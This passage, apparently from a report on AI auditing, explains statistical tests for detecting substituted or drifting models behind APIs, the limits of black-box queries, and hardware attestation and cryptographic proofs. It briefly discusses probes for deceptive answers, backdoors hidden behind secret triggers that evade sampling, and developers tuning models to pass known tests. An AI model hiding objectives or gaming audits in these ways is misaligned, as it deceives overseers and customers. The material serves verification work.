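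Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access needed to verify a claim and the access auditors can get. They looked for this gap in 21 laws, standards and policies from around the world and examined seven in detail. They rated SB 53's gap the most serious of the seven because, in their view, its claims about catastrophic risk require access that independent verifiers do not have. Singapore's AI Verify did best because many of its claims are narrow enough to test from outside.

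They accept that behavioural tests are good evidence for some claims. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example, or measure how biased its answers are on a given set of questions. For hidden objectives and deception, they want auditors to examine the model's internal states as well. They cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's activations. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

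The argument about evidence is sound, but the title overstates what the laws demand. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, summarise the results and avoid misleading statements. An auditor could check much of this from documents, logs and interviews. The law does not require the company to prove that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify, and their criticism applies best to readers who treat legal compliance as proof of safety.

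Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that examining internal states would not fully close the gap either. The researchers had to know which answers were deceptive to measure the probes' accuracy, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective does not have that information. In AuditBench, white-box tools often did no better than a well-designed conversation.

Seth and Sankarapu therefore also propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. An auditor can apply the same rule in a report. After a thorough set of cyberattack tests, the auditor could report that "these tests, on this checkpoint, brought out no serious help with cyberattacks", but not that the model is incapable of giving such help.

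## Testing a remote model by its answers

A customer who pays for a large hosted model may get answers from a smaller, cheaper one. An auditor who can only send prompts and read the replies cannot hash the weights or record activations, but can check whether the replies look like those of the model the customer paid for. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in many ways, and the auditor needs statistics to tell this ordinary variation from a substituted model.

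### False alarms and power

Suppose the named model answers "heads" 80 per cent of the time when asked to flip an imaginary coin. The auditor suspects the provider of using a cheaper model that answers "heads" half the time. Before asking 20 times, the auditor decides to flag the service if it answers "heads" 12 times or fewer.

The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest. The false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging an honest provider, is about 3 per cent here. The power, the chance of flagging a dishonest one, is about 87 per cent if the provider has replaced the model completely. But if the provider sent only 10 per cent of requests to the cheaper model and the rest to the real one, the service would answer "heads" 77 per cent of the time, and the power would fall to about 7 per cent. The auditor would then have to ask many more questions or find better ones.

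Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the two hypotheses like this:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

P_spec(y | x) is the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) is the same probability for the service. The prompts come from a set that the auditor has chosen. The false-alarm rate is Pr(flag | H₀) and the power is Pr(flag | H₁). If the provider sends a share p of requests to the real model and the rest to a substitute, then

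P_actual(y | x) = p × P_spec(y | x) + (1 − p) × P_alt(y | x)

An auditor who does not flag a service has not proved H₀. They may have asked too few questions, or questions that both models answer the same way.

To learn P_spec, the auditor needs a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model to run for comparison. If the model is open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can run one.

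### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a set of answers from the service with a set from the reference model. They measure the gap between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference model, z and z′ are two from the service, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is about 0. For k, Gao and colleagues mostly use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two strings have the same character or token.

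Suppose the reference model answers "cat" and "cot" and the service answers "dog" and "dot". "Cat" and "cot" match in two positions, and so do "dog" and "dot". Between the two sets, "cat" matches "dog" in no positions and "dot" in one, while "cot" matches "dog" in one and "dot" in two, so the average is 1 match. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

To judge whether 2 is large, the auditor can shuffle the four answers into new pairs and repeat the calculation. The other two ways of pairing them both give −1. (An estimate from so few answers can be negative, although the true distance cannot.) The real pairing gives the largest of the three values, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to prove anything. With four answers in each set, there are 35 ways to divide the eight answers, and the real division would beat all the others by chance only one time in 35.

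In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed or watermarked models. It could also detect light fine-tuning. After a model had made one pass through 1,000 examples of code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. The test flagged 11 of them, and an audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

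A flagged endpoint may still be running the expected model. The provider may have rounded the weights, added a watermark or implemented the random choice of words incorrectly. The endpoint's answers are not necessarily worse, either. On a coding test, differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

### Ranking one answer among many

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, so a provider could notice someone repeating the same 25 prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take prompts from real conversations and send each one to the service only once. The auditor also gets 100 answers to each prompt from the reference model. The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how far down the reference model's list of likely next words each chosen word was, and notes where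 the service's answer ranks among them.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If the service runs a different model, the ranks tend to bunch together, often because the reference model assigns lower probability to that model's words.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every substitution share from none to all. Against a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B compressed to 4 bits per weight, the rank test averaged 39 per cent and the MMD test 21 per cent. Against the 8-bit version, both averaged under 5 per cent, which is too low to be useful. The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. One company's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test rejected the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues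 restored the space, the MMD test rejected the service 21 per cent of the time.

### Why honest services give different answers

The missing space is a small case of a general problem. Two honest companies can serve the same weights and produce measurably different text, because each makes its own choices about how to run the model:

- **Temperature** controls how random the choice of words is. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two words with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at T = 1 have probabilities of 94 and 6 per cent at T = 0.5.
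- **Cutoffs** exclude the least likely words altogether.
- **Penalties** make words less likely once they have appeared in the answer.
- **Default system prompts** are standing instructions that the provider adds to the user's message.
- **Number precision** is how many bits the provider keeps for each weight.

Providers seldom document these choices. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. They found that 44 per cent did not follow the model's official message format. Some had added hidden instructions.

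Tiny additions to a prompt can cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues gave five small, otherwise unchanged models a system prompt of a single space and compared each with the same model without the prompt. The MMD test rejected three of the five. Across three system prompts, the MMD test wrongly rejected the model in 10 of 15 cases, and the rank test in 8.

An auditor can avoid these false alarms with a composite null hypothesis, which covers a whole set C of legitimate settings instead of just one. The service counts as honest if any setting in C explains its answers:

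H₀: for some setting c in C, P_actual(y | x) = P_spec,c(y | x) for every prompt x

Gao and colleagues used a small version of this, with two levels of precision in C, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers fitted neither. But widening C makes it easier for a dishonest provider to pass. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the MMD and rank tests to a set of 16 to 18 settings. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that replaced 10 per cent of its answers.

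### How API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies noticed that legitimate settings and partial substitution affect the answers differently. A higher temperature makes all of a service's answers a little less likely under the reference model, while swapping the model on 10 per cent of requests makes a few answers much less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. API-TAIL removes the general shift and then counts the answers that still stand out.

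1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service and gets one answer to each.
2. They run each answer through the reference model and calculate how surprising it is, using the score below.
3. They repeat this for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keep the temperature at which the scores add up to as near 0 as possible.
4. They count the answers that score above 3 at that temperature.
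5. They flag the service if the count exceeds a threshold, which they have set by auditing the reference model under each legitimate setting.

The score for an answer of L tokens at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²)

where both sums run over the tokens from 1 to L. The surprise of a token, sₜ, is −ln(probability the reference model gave it). Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise.

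Suppose an answer has ten words, and at each position the reference model gave one word a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent. The likelier word has a surprise of 0.22 and the rarer one 1.61. The expected surprise per word is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, and the variance per word is 0.31. An answer with two rarer words, the expected number, scores 0, while one with six scores about 3.2 and counts as standing out.

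To set the threshold, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits under each setting and finds the count that 95 per cent of them do not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts. In the four main experiments, it was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

The set of settings, C, has to be realistic. The developer of one of the tested models penalises repeated words on its own service. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of C, the test flagged the developer's endpoint in 27 per cent of audits with short answers, compared with 3.5 per cent when they included them.

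### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they had reason to think were honest, all serving either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. They then simulated dishonest providers by mixing answers from the claimed model with real answers from other models. With 200 requests and 10 per cent of the answers substituted, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute and type of request. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip.

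The table gives the power when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B. "Default settings" means that the service set the temperature and cutoffs, and answers were at most 400 tokens long.

| Substitute for 10% of answers | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
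| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The test failed almost completely in the last cell. Doubling the number of requests did not help, and the power never rose above 7 per cent, even when the old model wrote a quarter of the answers. Another provider's version of the old model was much easier to detect, so the way a company runs a substitute can hide it. Providers probably have less incentive to make this swap than the others, because both models have 27 billion weights and should cost about the same to run. But a customer who had paid for an audit of the new release would still get answers from the old one.

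The false-alarm figure also depends on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues could not inspect the weights, so they relied on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether the temperature setting worked. They left out ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, documented their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. An audit can flag such a service because of a real difference other than a swapped model. One of the ten openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones.

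The auditor also needs the full reference model. Many APIs return the probabilities of the 20 most likely words, but when Mei and colleagues used only those, the test's power on longer Qwen answers fell from 69 to 8 per cent. The words that reveal a substitute are mostly those to which the claimed model assigned very low probability.

### Simpler methods and compressed models

Several other methods need less equipment. Cai and colleagues tested most of them against providers that try to save money without being caught, especially by compressing the model.

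| Method | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Ask the model who it is | A system prompt that gives it another name. Questions about its size got right answers less than 5% of the time |
| Train a classifier to recognise its style | 8-bit versions of the same model |
| Compare benchmark scores | 8-bit versions, or a temperature the provider does not disclose |
| Set the temperature to 0 and look for identical answers | Differences in chips and software. No answers matched exactly in 100 queries |
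| Compare word probabilities | Providers that do not return them |

Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on models' answers to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80 per cent. Cai and colleagues used the same approach to tell original models from 8-bit versions, whose weights are rounded to save memory. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing.

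Benchmarks also missed compression because it barely changed the scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a large general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. A customer who cares only about such scores may not mind the change, but an auditor who has certified one set of weights cannot assume that its safety test results apply equally to the other.

Word probabilities are more sensitive and can even reveal that a model has been compressed, though different chips and software also change them slightly. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. In March 2025, some large providers returned no probabilities, and others returned only a few for each word.

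Asking a model for its name can also produce false accusations. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a genuine DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations.

### Watching which tools a model picks

Wang and colleagues test models by their choice of tools instead of their text. Many models now work as agents, calling tools such as calendars and email programs, and some services return only the tool call. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three for sending email, with a request that favours none of them. Models consistently choose some of these tools over others, and their choices differ from one model to another.

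The auditor uses 20 of these situations, repeats each 50 times and compares how often the service and the reference model pick each tool. This takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model when comparing it with itself. In the 15 cases with added system prompts, it gave one false alarm, while the MMD test gave ten.

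The tool test is weak at detecting partial substitution. It failed when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for half of the requests. With a newer pair, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it failed even when the cheaper model handled 60 per cent. API-TAIL is far better at detecting a small share of substituted answers, at least for open-weight models, while the tool test is less affected by a provider's harmless additions. An auditor could run both for a few dollars.

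### How often resellers serve something else

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints across three of the services and eight models. Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 24 (45.8 per cent) failed. The worst endpoint charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another reseller charged 9 per cent more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini and appeared to serve a version of Qwen2.5.

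In one of the odder substitutions, a service sold access to Gemini 2.0 Flash but seemed to be using the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it charged about seven times the newer model's price.

Three services are too few to estimate how common fraud is among resellers. Zhang and colleagues also identified the models mainly with a fingerprinting tool. Wang and colleagues found that an adapted version of that tool gave false alarms in 3 of their 15 cases with added system prompts. A hidden system prompt might explain some of the failures, but it is unlikely to make GPT-5 resemble a small model from a different company.

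OpenRouter's results look better, though they depend on the test. Wang and colleagues examined nine OpenRouter endpoints that served open-weight models. The MMD test rejected eight, the rank test seven and the tool test two. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent, which suggests that the providers had added text. The tool test accepted four of those five. Nobody outside the companies knows what the endpoints were running, so the study cannot show which test was right. Wang and colleagues also tested nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, and all nine matched OpenAI's own service.

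### When the weights are secret

OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-5, so an auditor cannot run a copy. The auditor can still check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from OpenAI's official API, as Wang and colleagues did.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this very cheap. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and record how often it makes each choice. They collect 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from the official service, then 50 to each from the reseller. A standard statistical test compares the two sets of counts for each question, and a formula combines the five results so that strong evidence from one question can determine the outcome.

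Each audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. In trials with four claimed models and 15 possible substitutes for each, the audit was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time on average. Simulations suggest that the counts can also be used to estimate the share of traffic a substitute handles. With 500 answers to each question, the estimates were typically within two percentage points of the true share.

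The test is less reliable if the reseller changes the settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent of audits after each minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona, even though the reseller in the experiment was still using the right model. The questions are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest reseller could send them to the real model.

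Long conversations cause false alarms as well. Tian took reference answers from new conversations and compared them with answers the same models gave late in long ones. When asked for a random digit, a Gemma model chose 3 in 94 per cent of new conversations, but late in long ones it chose 7 in 77 per cent. The MMD test rejected the genuine model in at least 55 per cent of trials for each of the nine models Tian examined.

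An auditor can reduce false alarms by giving the official model the same conversation and ranking the reseller's reply among the official replies, much as in the test by Zhu and colleagues. On two closed models, this reduced false alarms to 5.6 per cent. After four replies, it detected 81 per cent of the sessions in which a substitute was answering. For Claude Sonnet, the official replies for one such audit cost about $0.45.

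All of these methods rely on the official service as the reference. If OpenAI itself replaced the model behind a name, the reference would change too, and a reseller that forwarded requests honestly would still match it. An outsider can check the vendor only by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can give evidence of drift, a change in behaviour under the same name, but even unchanged answers do not show that the model was ever the one the vendor described.

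### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions on mathematics, medicine, coding and other subjects. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT daily and monthly to catch changes that a comparison of two versions would miss.

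Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed many readers' conclusion that the results proved GPT-4 was getting worse. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the March version appeared much more accurate. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

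Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any capability. A model's capabilities come mainly from its long and expensive first stage of training. Later fine-tuning affects how it uses them, so the same ability may need a slightly different prompt. The coding results were also weak evidence of lost capability because, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, Chen and colleagues checked whether the models' code ran, not whether it did the right thing.

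The 84 and 51 per cent figures come from a version of the paper that also tests composite numbers, so the all-prime test does not explain them. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. The June score is consistent with that, but the March score is too high. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 working through problems step by step less often when asked. That is still a change in behaviour, but the June model might have done well with another prompt. Zou later told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

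The distinction may not have mattered much to a company whose software relied on the old prompts, because the software could fail either way. But it matters a great deal to an auditor of dangerous abilities, because a model that starts refusing questions about explosives after an update may still be able to answer them.

### Testing for drift every day

Any of the tests that compare two sets of answers can also detect drift, if the auditor saved answers from the earlier version. Gao and colleagues suggest using theirs this way. But repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the results are independent, daily tests for 30 days would give at least one false alarm about 79 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰).

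Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor chooses a behaviour, such as toxicity, and scores the old and new answers to each prompt from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two versions differ, then bets that the next pair will differ in the same way. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and updates it after each prompt:

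new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) ÷ e^ε

The function φ is the network's bet, and ε is how much change the auditor will tolerate. If nothing has changed, the bets are no better than fair, and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and raise the alarm at £20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent over the whole series. If the service has changed and each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2, the wealth passes £20 after 17 prompts.

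Richter and colleagues tried this test on Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning had removed its safety training to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 answers, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80 per cent of the time. It needed fewer answers to detect the more altered ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

The tolerance is useful because vendors often make small improvements that should not count as a breach. A regulator that had certified a model might set ε to 0, while a company fine-tuning its own model for translation might accept a slight change in tone. But the test detects changes only in the behaviour the auditor scores, so a toxicity test could miss that a model had become worse at medicine. The auditor must also have saved the old answers before the change, because outsiders cannot query a version once the vendor has withdrawn it.

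## What queries cannot establish, and what attestation adds

An auditor who can only send requests can often tell whether a service's answers resemble those of the advertised model. Safety claims are harder to check this way because they cover requests nobody has sent and the service's future behavior.

### Clean answers and rare failures

Suppose an auditor sends a service n requests, picked at random from the kind its customers send, and none of the answers is harmful. As with the 300 products that passed in a row, the limit on the true rate of harmful answers, p, is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

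(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a thousand clean answers put the rate of harmful answers below about 0.3 per cent, and a million put it below about 3 in a million. A service that answers a billion requests a day could meet the second limit and still give almost 3,000 harmful answers a day.

The limit applies only to the mix of requests that the auditor sampled. If one request in 100 is in Welsh, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten Welsh requests, and ten clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in Welsh. The limit also doesn't rule out failures on inputs that the sample was unlikely to include. Suppose a backdoor is triggered by one particular string of 12 lower-case letters in a prompt. There are about 95 million billion such strings, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have about one chance in 95 billion of finding the right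 one. The failure rate on ordinary requests would be practically zero, but an attacker who knew the string would succeed every time.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble the sampled ones. This assumption is reasonable for the average error rate of a customer-service chatbot, but not for deliberate misuse, because people who want to misuse a model choose their requests carefully.

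### A service is more than a model

A provider may also answer auditors differently than it answers customers. If it does, even a flawless test measures only the service the auditor received.

An honest provider's answers depend on more than the model's weights. Hidden prompts and numerical precision also affect them, which complicates substitution tests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) mentions two other factors: the amount of earlier conversation the model can see and the reasoning budget, which limits how long it can work on a problem before answering. The provider may also reuse a stored answer to a similar request.

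Casper and colleagues add that an auditor with black-box access cannot study filters separately from the model. Suppose a service refuses all 1,000 requests for malware. The auditor can report that the service refused them, but cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked a model that would have complied. Customers see the same result either way, but the difference matters if the company uses the model without the filter in another product, or if someone steals the weights.

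The finding also covers only the days of the test, and an outsider who cannot see the company's release records has to test again to find out whether it still holds.

### The bouncer's excuse

An auditor can ask a service to explain its decisions, but the service can lie. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a service that does so to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

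Suppose a bank refuses loans to people over 60 who earn less than £30,000, but lends to younger people on the same income. A 62-year-old who earns £25,000 applies, is refused, and asks why. The bank's software replies with a made-up rule, "we refuse anyone who earns less than £30,000", which leaves out age but gives the same result for this applicant. The explanation fits everything the applicant knows, since they do earn less than that and the bank did refuse them. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user with one decision and one explanation cannot expose this kind of lie. Such a rule is easy to find, because for any one applicant, half of all possible rules that ignore age give the result the bank needs.

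A second applicant can expose the lie. If a 40-year-old who matches the first applicant in everything except age gets the loan, the bank's stated rule is false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair, and prove that every service that discriminates in this way has at least one such pair.

Finding one may take many attempts. They trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers and counted four features, including age and sex, as forbidden grounds for a decision. When they replaced all four of a customer's values with those of another customer, the decision changed in 4.25 per cent of cases. When they replaced only the entry for sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27 per cent. They estimated that a user would need to test 160 pairs and 2,555 pairs respectively to be 99 per cent confident that the service did not discriminate.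 (The formula behind the rule of three, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives lower figures of about 106 and 1,700.)

A rejected applicant cannot make hundreds of test applications, and the bank could limit how many it accepts. A regulator could make that many, however, and campaigners against discrimination have long used matched pairs of people to test clubs. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on a service's explanations, but much weaker evidence against querying, since further queries expose the lie. Explanations can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive. Casper and colleagues note that the explanations language models produce for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

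### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need more than black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, rejected their list of black-box limitations point by point in a post on her blog, mathbabe, titled *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

Where possible, O'Neil's audits use all the historical data on how a system treated real people, and they do not rely on invented inputs. O'Neil thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix. O'Neil does not mind if a system's reasoning is flawed, as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

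This approach works well for claims such as "this software rejects women no more often than equally qualified men". The harm shows up in the records, as it did in ProPublica's study of COMPAS. But O'Neil's method requires the company to hand over its records, so API access is not enough. It also cannot cover a model that nobody has used yet, or a kind of misuse that nobody has tried.

Casper and colleagues are right that queries cannot establish claims such as "this model cannot help anyone build a weapon", because a little fine-tuning may bring out knowledge that did not appear in any test. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

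Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between the two. They compare access to a system's training data, its training procedure, its design without the weights, and the finished model. They argue that only access to the finished model can settle how the system behaves, because the same data or the same procedure can produce models that behave differently. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

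Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law requires fewer than 1 per cent of a service's answers to be harmful, and an auditor collects 100 answers, none of them harmful. If the law presumes that the company complies, the company passes, because nothing contradicts the presumption. If the law presumes that it does not comply, 100 answers are too few, because a service with a failure rate of 1 per cent would still produce 100 harmless answers 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). By the rule of three, the company would need about 300. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who carries the burden of proof before anyone can say how much testing is enough. New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring software require enough data to be "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that key parts of this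 requirement are unclear.

Cen and Alur do not contradict Casper and colleagues, because a minimum may not be sufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking software around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This unintentionally promoted emotional posts, and those that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula might have questioned it sooner.

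They go too far, however, in stating that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. For a remote service, such a guarantee requires evidence that the auditor tested the same system that customers use.

### How attestation works

Hardware can supply this evidence. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. According to Cai and colleagues, NVIDIA has built this into its Hopper and Blackwell AI chips. In simplified form, a customer can use it to check a model like this:

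1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes what customers need to check its signatures.
2. When the service starts, the chip hashes the code that it loads, and that code hashes the weights.
3. The customer sends a random number, so that the vendor cannot reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those an auditor has published.
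6. The customer sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the vendor cannot divert them to another model on the way.

The hash of the code matters as much as the hash of the weights, because a program could load the right weights and then not use them. Cai and colleagues therefore want the serving software to be open source, so that outsiders can examine the code that was hashed, though the weights can stay secret. If the hashes also cover the system prompt and the filters, a customer can detect changes to those too. Attestation gives no information about anything the vendor runs outside the protected area.

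Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protection. Output fell from 117 to 99 tokens a second, or about 15 per cent, with one request at a time, and from 971 to 943, or about 3 per cent, with 64 requests at once. Busy services would therefore lose little speed, and Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is vendors' willingness to offer attestation.

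Some companies offer attestation. Apple announced in 2024 that its devices would send AI requests only to servers that could attest to running software listed in a public log. In 2025, the start-up Tinfoil began selling access to open-weight models running inside NVIDIA's protected hardware. But attestation was still not a normal part of using a large hosted model by November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) said that users could not check which model had answered them.

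A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor. Song points out that this means trusting the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware (the software built into the chip) and the chip's ability to keep secrets. This trust can be misplaced. In 2024, researchers published BadRAM, an attack that let someone with physical access to a machine defeat the protection in some AMD processors. AMD released a fix, but a vendor always has physical access to its own machines. Attestation also works only on certain chips, and Song notes that these don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

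### Running the audit inside the hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, where the auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The hardware then signs the results together with the hash of the model that produced them.

This would expose the company in the earlier example, which tested one checkpoint and released another, because the hash in the signed test results would differ from the hash the released service reported to its customers.

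Attestation would also make audit results last longer. A customer in June could check whether the service still runs the code and weights that an auditor tested in March. If it does, the March results still apply, though new kinds of attack may have made the tests out of date.

### Proofs of single answers

Zero-knowledge proofs can link an answer to a model without relying on a chip manufacturer. The vendor commits to the weights once, then supplies an answer with a proof that those weights produced it.

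These proofs have recently become practical for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, an older system. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system that anyone can download. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the performance of FlashProve, which comes from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. All three systems ran on GPUs.

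| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.2 MB | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

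FlashProve's task is easier than the size of its model suggests, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much time per chip as ordinary serving, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Proving tokens with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

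A vendor could use less computing by proving only some answers. Suppose customers could demand a proof for one answer in 1,000, chosen at random after the answers arrived. At 72 times the computing needed for an answer, the proofs would add about 7 per cent to the vendor's total. If the vendor had substituted another model for a tenth of its answers, 29 such demands would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the substitution (1 − 0.9²⁹).

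*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another way to reduce the computation needed for a proof, which is to commit to all the numbers that the model computes but open only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and a customer can check the 3.4 MB proof in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof covers only part of the computation and discloses the weights along the path.

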